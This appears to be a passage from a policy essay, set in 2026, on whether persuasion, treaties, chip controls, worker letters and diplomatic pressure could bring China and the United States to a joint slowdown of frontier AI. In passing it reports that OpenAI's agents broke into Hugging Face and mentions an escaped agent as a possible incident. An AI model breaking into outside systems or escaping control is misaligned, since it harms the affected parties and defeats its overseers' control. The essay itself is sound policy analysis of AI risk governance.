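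Kyle Chan's objection in *China is scared of AI* (September 2026) is harder to answer. He argued that Chinese companies and officials think the point at which AI rapidly improves itself is still far off. They have less computing power and have progressed more slowly. People who expect no crisis soon have little reason to accept a slowdown, even if they agree that a crisis would be terrible.

Chan also wrote that Chinese political leaders do not warn that superhuman AI threatens humanity's existence. But on 16 November *Qiushi*, the party's main theoretical journal, gave a similar warning, that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The journal did not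 call for slowing down, and some readers may take the warning for its own opinion. Zhipu, meanwhile, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

Beijing's official language about AI risk can no longer plausibly be dismissed as public relations for foreigners, because *Qiushi* is a journal for party members and the Politburo study session was a domestic event. But the leaders can believe all of it and still want to build the systems first, as many American developers do. To persuade them to hold back, experts would have to change the leaders' views on how soon the danger will arrive and whether a joint limit would reduce it.

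### A proposal from China's security establishment

In September 2026 a researcher close to China's security establishment raised the subject of stopping training. Liu Chong directs a research centre at CICIR, the think tank of the Ministry of State Security. In an article on 28 September, days after Xi's visit to Washington, he proposed that the two countries first agree on what their terms mean. According to Báo Mới's *Quản lý rủi ro AI*, a Vietnamese report, he wanted them to settle three questions:

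- how much autonomy makes a model dangerous;
- when a model's behaviour counts as a security incident;
- when a developer should slow or stop training.

Liu thinks AI changes too fast for a fixed line between safe and unsafe. He would track how risks develop and match a response to each level of risk. Neither country would have to share model parameters or adopt the other's policy. He hopes this minimal arrangement could survive fiercer competition.

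Shared definitions would matter, because an answer to the third question would amount to a conditional pause. It would also help in an emergency, when officials have no time to argue about whether an escaped agent is an incident. The proposal isn't neutral, however. Liu also called on American companies to disclose more, because most of their best models are closed to outsiders. Many leading Chinese models are open, so that demand would fall mainly on the Americans.

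His colleague Li Yan, who directs CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, compared the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Li wrote in *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓* that neither country would pause alone, for fear of losing ground in computing, military AI and industrial standards. She asked whether the two could find a way to control the pace of development together.

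Beijing has rejected a slowdown as Americans have presented it, but Li asks about one that would bind both countries. An article by a think-tank director does not commit anyone to a slowdown, but the security establishment has its own researchers working on the question. American experts can meet those researchers, while voters and protesters can hardly reach the security establishment at all.

### Chosen experts, suspicious governments

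The access that makes Chinese experts useful also limits what they can say. University presidents are generally party officials, and research priorities follow national ones. A scientist who publicly demanded that China unilaterally halt frontier training would probably lose that access. Fu Ying has warned about catastrophic risk, but when she presented CnAISDA she also disputed Bengio's warnings about open models, which are China's strength, and argued that they are safer in some ways than closed ones. She may well be right to defend them, but a foreign listener can't tell how much of her argument is her own judgement and how much is national policy.

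Distrust of foreign motives weakens even good arguments. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development but also wanted to "keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". China's foreign ministry answered that "narratives of threat" disrupt global AI governance. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, said Beijing viewed a slowdown as an American attempt at technological dominance, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Trump drew the opposite conclusion, saying that only China was happy about the warnings.

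Chip controls add to the problem. Liu Lina of Renmin University told China Review News Agency that holding talks with China while containing it weakens the basis for negotiation. The American government has also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, on a trade blacklist, which may discourage joint work even on safety. Other countries may be better placed to help. Singapore has worked with the same academy on testing models for weaknesses, and Britain's AI institute has approached Chinese organisations.

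Experts can also lose influence when the officials they have persuaded leave office. Trump cancelled Biden's main order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025, and the founding director of the American AI Safety Institute resigned soon afterwards. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Washington faces this turnover every four years. Without agencies that can test models and set thresholds, the backing of two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process".

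Meeting regularly somewhat protects a dialogue from political disruption. Brookings and Tsinghua have kept meeting through two changes of U.S. president and a pandemic. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, recommends copying the two countries' regular talks on military safety at sea, which are narrow and useful to both. But Beijing cancelled even those talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

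### Would China comply with a treaty?

Even if persuasion succeeded and China signed, its government would still have to enforce the limit. ControlAI's treaty plan, *A Narrow Path*, would halt the most powerful models for 20 years. It relies on national regulators that are independent of politicians and can shut down training runs, withdraw licences and prosecute offenders.

China has no regulator independent of the Communist Party. In 2020 the authorities blocked the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, at the last moment, after its founder Jack Ma had publicly criticised regulators. The episode suggests that Chinese regulators can act very fast against a powerful company when the leadership wants it, but they could not be expected to act against an AI laboratory that the leadership was protecting. How strictly they regulated AI would therefore depend on how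 convinced the leadership was that strict regulation was needed.

Local officials are another weak point because their careers and budgets depend heavily on growth, and a leading laboratory or data centre brings investment and prestige. During the clean-air campaign of 2013–2017, officials in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment. Compliance improved after Beijing sent its own inspectors. Central inspectors could also visit data centres, but a forbidden training run would be harder to recognise than smoke from a factory.

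Companies could also evade the limit without official help. *A Narrow Path* sets its limits largely by computing power, so a developer might train several smaller models below the threshold and combine them, or use grey-market chips. American companies might try this too, but more Chinese companies might take the risk because they have weaker internal oversight and face less predictable enforcement. Party committees inside Chinese companies could enforce a limit if the party cared enough.

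China's civil nuclear industry is a more encouraging precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects some Chinese facilities and works with national regulators who sit under party-led ministries. The regulators' competence and central support have made up for their lack of independence. But as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China chooses which facilities to offer for inspection. An AI treaty with the same exception would be worth little.

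The remaining danger is that the leadership itself decides to cheat. Suppose secret training is worth 20 to Beijing, inspectors have a 60% chance of catching it, and the penalty is losing foreign chips worth 50. The expected penalty is 0.6 × 50 = 30, which is more than 20, so Beijing complies. Once China can make most of its own chips, foreign ones might be worth only 10 to it. The expected penalty would then be 6, which is less than 20, so Beijing would cheat.

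Persuading Chinese leaders that the secret training is dangerous would change this calculation. If they believed it had a 5% chance of producing a system they could not control, and counted that disaster as a loss of 1,000, their expected loss would rise by 50, and they would comply even without inspectors. The numbers are invented to illustrate why persuasion matters after a treaty is signed as well as before.

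Persuading Beijing alone would not be enough. If Chinese leaders came to suspect that the United States was secretly training a stronger system, matching it might be worth 80 to them instead of 20. That is more than the combined 56 they would expect to lose from inspections and loss of control, so they would cheat even if they believed every warning about the danger. They would have some grounds for suspicion, since in 2002 the United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences once it wanted such defences more than the treaty.

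## Can pressure in democracies reach governments that do not face voters?

Public pressure in democracies can affect Beijing only through intermediaries. Campaigners could try five: the American government, the companies that supply AI chips, smaller countries that could host negotiations, foreign governments acting for Chinese citizens, and the staff of AI companies. The American government looks the most promising, and several of the others depend on it. An objection to all five is that such pressure works only on democracies, so the West would slow down while China carried on.

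### Moving Washington first

Some supporters of an agreement think the United States is a bigger obstacle than China. A speaker on the podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are* argues that American companies are betting vast sums on machines that could do almost anything a person can do at a computer. The speaker says China is running several different races, although its developers also want to keep up with American models.

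Beijing is officially more open to global AI rules than Washington. MIRI notes that China's foreign ministry supported United Nations talks in October 2023 on an international institution to govern AI. Trump, by contrast, rejects "globalist regulation" of any kind. If American reluctance is what prevents an agreement that both governments could accept, pressure on Washington alone could be enough to make one possible.

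A president can also start with an offer. In a June 1963 speech, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same. He gave up little, since underground tests could continue, and Khrushchev could respond without seeming to give in to a threat. The test ban treaty followed within two months.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a much larger sacrifice. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

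The main weakness of this route is that Beijing gives up nothing by supporting global rules while Washington refuses them. China can back a treaty on autonomous weapons for the same reason, so its statements don't establish what it would sign. Washington could find out only by making a serious offer, and a conditional one like Kennedy's would let it do so while giving up little. Timing is a difficulty for campaigners because voters cannot choose another president until November 2028.

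### The chip supply chain

PauseAI also describes a way to stop frontier AI without a treaty. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use for training, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML builds the machines that print the chips' circuits. PauseAI argues that if any of the three stopped, the whole industry would have to pause. It wants supporters to lobby these companies and the governments with power over them. Nvidia is in California, TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, so all three are subject to elected governments.

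PauseAI overstates Nvidia's position. A halt at Nvidia would not stop Google, which trains its models on chips it designs itself. TSMC and ASML are much harder to avoid. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's treaty work, Scher (2025) estimates that about three factories in the world make the main processors in AI chips.

Governments have already used the bottleneck in advanced chipmaking to restrict China. Since 2019 the Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping its most advanced machines there, and it later restricted some older models too. As a result, Chinese chipmakers still struggle to match TSMC. But the pressure for these restrictions came from American officials and had little to do with Dutch voters. The restrictions also cost ASML some sales to one country, whereas a general halt to AI chip sales would cost TSMC a large part of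 its business. Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence, so its government is unlikely to cut off American companies against Washington's wishes.

A halt by TSMC would also hurt American developers more than Chinese ones. American developers would keep the chips they already had but get few new ones, while China's supply would continue to grow because its largest chipmaker, SMIC, produces AI chips on older equipment. MIRI instead proposes that inspectors track every chip that leaves the same factories. Tracking would burden the companies much less than a halt and would support a limit that covers both countries.

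Voters have more direct influence over where the chips go. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, reported in July that a moratorium on new data centres was becoming a mainstream idea among House Democrats. Opponents of data centres have concrete grievances, such as electricity bills and noise, which campaigns about extinction lack. But a company that can't build in Virginia may build in the Gulf, so a national moratorium could leave more chips beyond the reach of American law and make a later limit harder to enforce.

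### Smaller countries as hosts

A country that hosts negotiations decides whom to invite and what to put on the agenda. Britain invited China to the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park despite objections from politicians in the governing party. At the summit, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". An earlier edition of MIRI's list of promising signals from China includes China's signature.

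Voters can push for a summit fairly easily, because hosting one is cheap and makes the host look good. But voters don't seem to have been the reason for the Bletchley summit. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in May 2023 and announced the summit two weeks later.

Later summits showed how little control a host has over who signs. At Seoul in May 2024, China took part but did not sign the ministers' statement. At Paris in February 2025, China signed the declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. All these texts were non-binding, so neither China nor the United States was avoiding a legal duty by not signing.

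Hosts also depend on the superpowers they invite, and a government that needs American chips may hesitate to convene talks that Washington dislikes. In August 2026 China's foreign ministry objected to American demands that other countries choose a side in AI, according to Caixin Global's *Business Brief (Aug. 20)* (2026). Its opposition to rival blocs gives Beijing a reason to attend talks, though China also has its own AI partnerships to promote.

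Washington and Beijing now talk directly, so they need a go-between less than they did in 2023. A middle power could be more useful in bringing in the countries that make chip equipment or host foreign data centres, since a US–Chinese limit could be evaded without their participation.

### The boomerang pattern

*Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), by Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, describes how people whose government refuses to listen may contact groups abroad. Those groups press their own governments or an international body to put pressure on the original government. Keck and Sikkink called this the boomerang pattern because the complaint leaves the country and comes back with more force.

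After the 1976 coup in Argentina, the military secretly killed thousands of people, and relatives and human rights groups passed evidence abroad. The United States cut military aid and held up export credits. In 1978 the junta agreed to let in investigators from the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights in return for the credits, and disappearances fell sharply around that time.

Keck and Sikkink found that campaigns to pressure a government from abroad do best when identifiable people suffer bodily harm and a short, clear chain of causes links the harm to those responsible. The target government must also have something to lose, such as aid or its reputation.

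China's record is mostly one of small concessions:

- **Trade status.** In May 1993 Bill Clinton made the renewal of China's normal trade terms depend on progress in human rights. Beijing made few changes, American exporters lobbied against the policy, and a year later he renewed the terms without the condition.
- **A World Bank loan.** Tibetan exiles and their supporters campaigned against a project to resettle about 58,000 mostly poor farmers in an area of Qinghai that Tibetans regard as theirs. In July 2000, after a critical internal review, China withdrew its request for the money and said it would pay for the project itself.
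- **Prisoners.** China released the dissidents Wei Jingsheng and Wang Dan into exile in 1997 and 1998, around the time of two presidential summits. It also signed the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 but has never ratified it.

Under foreign pressure, China's leadership made concessions that required little sacrifice, as it did with its own citizens. The World Bank had leverage over its own loan but not over the policy, because Beijing didn't need the money.

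Foreign pressure can also hurt the people it is meant to help. Jamie Gruffydd-Jones argued in *Hostile Forces* (2022) that the Communist Party often publicises criticism from rival governments, because citizens who see it as an attack on China become less sympathetic to the cause behind it. An AI slowdown would be especially vulnerable to this tactic, since state media already describe it as containment.

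For frontier AI, the pattern fails at its first step, which requires a Chinese group with a grievance that is willing to contact foreigners. Chinese law makes such contact dangerous, and the main harm lies in the future and has no identifiable victims. Foreign governments might well help a Chinese AI researcher who was detained for speaking out, but changing what Chinese laboratories train would be much harder.

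### Pressure from AI workers

Frontier developers depend on a few thousand specialists whom rivals would gladly hire, so their staff can pressure them in a way that marchers cannot. Staff know the technology, so their warnings are also a form of elite persuasion.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They asked for the means to slow down if necessary and did not demand an immediate slowdown. Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that some signatories were senior executives.

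Their employers responded warmly. OpenAI said that AI might eventually advance so fast that the world would need to pace it, and offered to contribute to work led by the US government (statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. Sam Altman agreed and said it had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Elon Musk, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and others in the industry also expressed support.

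Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that someone can check whether they keep their promises.
2. Companies in democracies agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

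Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do so too. By late November, Anthropic had started working with such evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then proposed American legislation that would include "speed limits" on AI systems that improve themselves.

It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. A week before it appeared, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the breach the first he had experienced "viscerally" and said it made OpenAI pause training. The breach was also one of Amodei's two reasons, along with AI's growing role in building new AI. The workers and their bosses were probably reacting to the same events. That would explain why this letter went so much better than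 the one against Google's military contract, in which employees asked the company to give up business.

The US government gave the workers less. Trump answered Amodei's essay with "whoever wins AI, wins". In late September the White House and the leading companies signed a voluntary accord, which Amodei says encourages steps similar to outside evaluation. Officials also set up the incident channel with China, but neither the accord nor the channel slows anyone's AI development.

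Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting company leaders control the slowdown and police their own industry. He points out that Anthropic is currently ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. An agreed pace could protect the leading companies from newer rivals. Many of the workers also stand to become rich when their companies go public, which makes their letter more impressive but may limit how much they will ask for.

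This kind of pressure would reach Chinese laboratories only through their own staff, who cannot safely organise such a letter. Still, American employees' warnings carry some weight with Chinese engineers who read them, and those warnings are harder to dismiss as a government plot.

### Would the West pause while China wins?

Amodei shares the fear that a slowdown could give China the lead. He wants pacing to gain perhaps a year or two for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei's essay is also where he asks Washington to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese access to data centres abroad. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian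 states must not build powerful AI first.

Beijing replied to the essay within two days. The foreign ministry complained about "narratives of threat", and Global Times called the essay "packed with containment provisions" (Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026)). On 9 September the commerce ministry had already accused Washington of seeking a "computing power monopoly", after American agencies said Chinese companies were copying the abilities of American models on an industrial scale (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)).

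Beijing rejected a plan that would have slowed American companies a little and Chinese companies a lot, so its answer doesn't indicate how it would treat a limit that applied equally to both. It does show that calls for restraint are poorly received when they come from people who also want to stay ahead.

How much the United States could lose by slowing down depends on the size of its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put American computing power at about ten times China's, and estimated that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. Each further step in capability needs several times more computing power, so giving some up costs less time than one might expect. Halving it would cost about

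log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3 of that advantage, or 0.3 × 12–24 months ≈ 4–7 months.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six to seven months behind the United States. Halving American computing power could use up most or all of that lead if Chinese progress continued at the same pace. But Chinese developers learn from American models, copy proven methods and save money by avoiding dead ends. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies advanced more slowly, Chinese ones would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. The article concludes that restricting American developers' resources would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

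This answers the objection well for a delay of several months, but PauseAI wants an open-ended halt, and Lifland thinks the slowdown needs to last many years, far longer than the American lead. Chinese developers could eventually make their own advances, and the more they made, the less an American slowdown would delay them.

The history of biological weapons also gives the objection some support. In 1969 Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union, and in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that banned them but had no inspections. The Soviet government secretly expanded its programme to employ tens of thousands of people, and in 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. The United States lost little by giving up the weapons because it still had nuclear ones. A country that gave up frontier AI would have no obvious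 substitute if its rival cheated.

### A treaty that binds only when rivals join

Campaigners answer that they aren't asking for one-sided restraint. Da Rui and Fournes agree that pausing alone is no long-term solution, and want to prepare leaders to sign "when their peers do". A treaty can make this a legal condition by taking effect only after particular countries have ratified it.

An example with invented payoffs shows why this matters. Suppose each government would value the possible outcomes as follows, with higher numbers better.

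| | The rival limits AI | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It limits AI** | 3 | 0 |
| **It races** | 4 | 1 |

Without a treaty, each government does better by racing, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both governments therefore race and get 1. Now suppose they can sign a treaty that takes effect only if both sign. A government that refuses gets 1 whatever its rival does. A government that signs gets 3 if its rival also signs, and still gets 1 if its rival refuses, because it remains free to race, so signing can't leave it worse off.

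The example assumes that both governments prefer a joint limit to a joint race, but a leader who is confident of winning may prefer the race. In the table, either government could still get 4 by signing and then cheating. The condition protects a country only from a rival that stays out, so inspections are needed to protect it from one that signs and cheats.

An AI treaty would have to name China among the countries that must ratify it before it takes effect. The Montreal Protocol instead required ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's use of CFCs. A similar rule based on computing power might not require China, since a country with ten times China's computing power holds about 91% of the two countries' total. But any named country can keep a treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests names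 44 countries and still isn't in force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Naming only the few countries that can train frontier systems would reduce that risk.

MIRI's proposal deals with countries that stay out. The version Scher presented in 2025 has 16 articles and would create an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Members would ban large training runs, monitor medium-sized ones and move their AI chips into facilities that the agency can watch. The rules would cover anyone with more than about eight top-end chips, which cost $200,000 to $300,000. Members could also demand an inspection if they suspected a secret data centre. Scher admits that small data centres would be hard to find and that the plan's ban on AI research would be even harder to verify.

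Treaty members would first try to keep chips from non-members, which is feasible while so few factories make chips. If a country went ahead anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, destroy its AI infrastructure. These measures could work against a small country with one large data centre. But China makes some of its own chips and has nuclear weapons, and a strike on its data centres might start the catastrophe that the treaty was meant to prevent. MIRI's plan can therefore work even if many countries stay outside the treaty, as long as neither superpower is among them.

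### Would chip restrictions bring Beijing to the table?

American voters could plausibly get Congress to tighten chip sales to China, because people who fear AI and people who fear China would both support it. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that stricter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and that such a lead would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. A government that expected to lose the race would have more to gain from stopping it. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* replied that Anthropic takes its beliefs about China on faith and ignores contrary evidence.

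Much of the evidence goes against Anthropic's position. Chinese officials spent the 2024 Geneva meeting complaining about export controls. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety could look like if Washington also restricted China's access to the computing power it needs.

Restrictions haven't driven Beijing away from talks altogether. Xi met Trump three days after the controls of November 2026. In the autumn of 2025, Washington extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and Beijing responded with sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need. The two governments suspended both measures when Trump and Xi met in Busan. The resulting bargain was about the restrictions and did nothing for AI safety.

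A Soviet case suggests that restrictions the public wins through a legislature can backfire and outlast their purpose. American supporters of Soviet Jews who wanted to leave persuaded Congress to deny normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. The law, the Jackson–Vanik amendment, took effect in January 1975. Moscow cancelled a trade agreement within days, and Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. It recovered to about 51,000 in 1979, when Soviet leaders wanted an arms treaty and American grain. Congress kept the law in force for Russia until 2012, two decades after Russians had become free to leave.

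A chip ban written into law could have the same fault, because a president could not offer to lift it in return for a limit on AI. Beijing is also preparing to do without American chips. In 2025 Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying a chip Nvidia had designed for China. A commentary from Fudan University describes Washington's more recent policy of approving some sales as a compromise between keeping the Chinese market and denying China a stable supply. If Chinese leaders regard the supply as unreliable anyway, an offer to restore it is worth less to them.

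Campaigners who want both export controls and a treaty would do better to ask for a law that lets the president relax the controls for chips in data centres that international inspectors can monitor. China would then get computing power for running AI services if it accepted checks on training. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a similar bargain, in which countries get civilian nuclear technology in return for giving up nuclear weapons. Beijing might still refuse inspectors, but it could no longer say that the controls existed only to hold China back.
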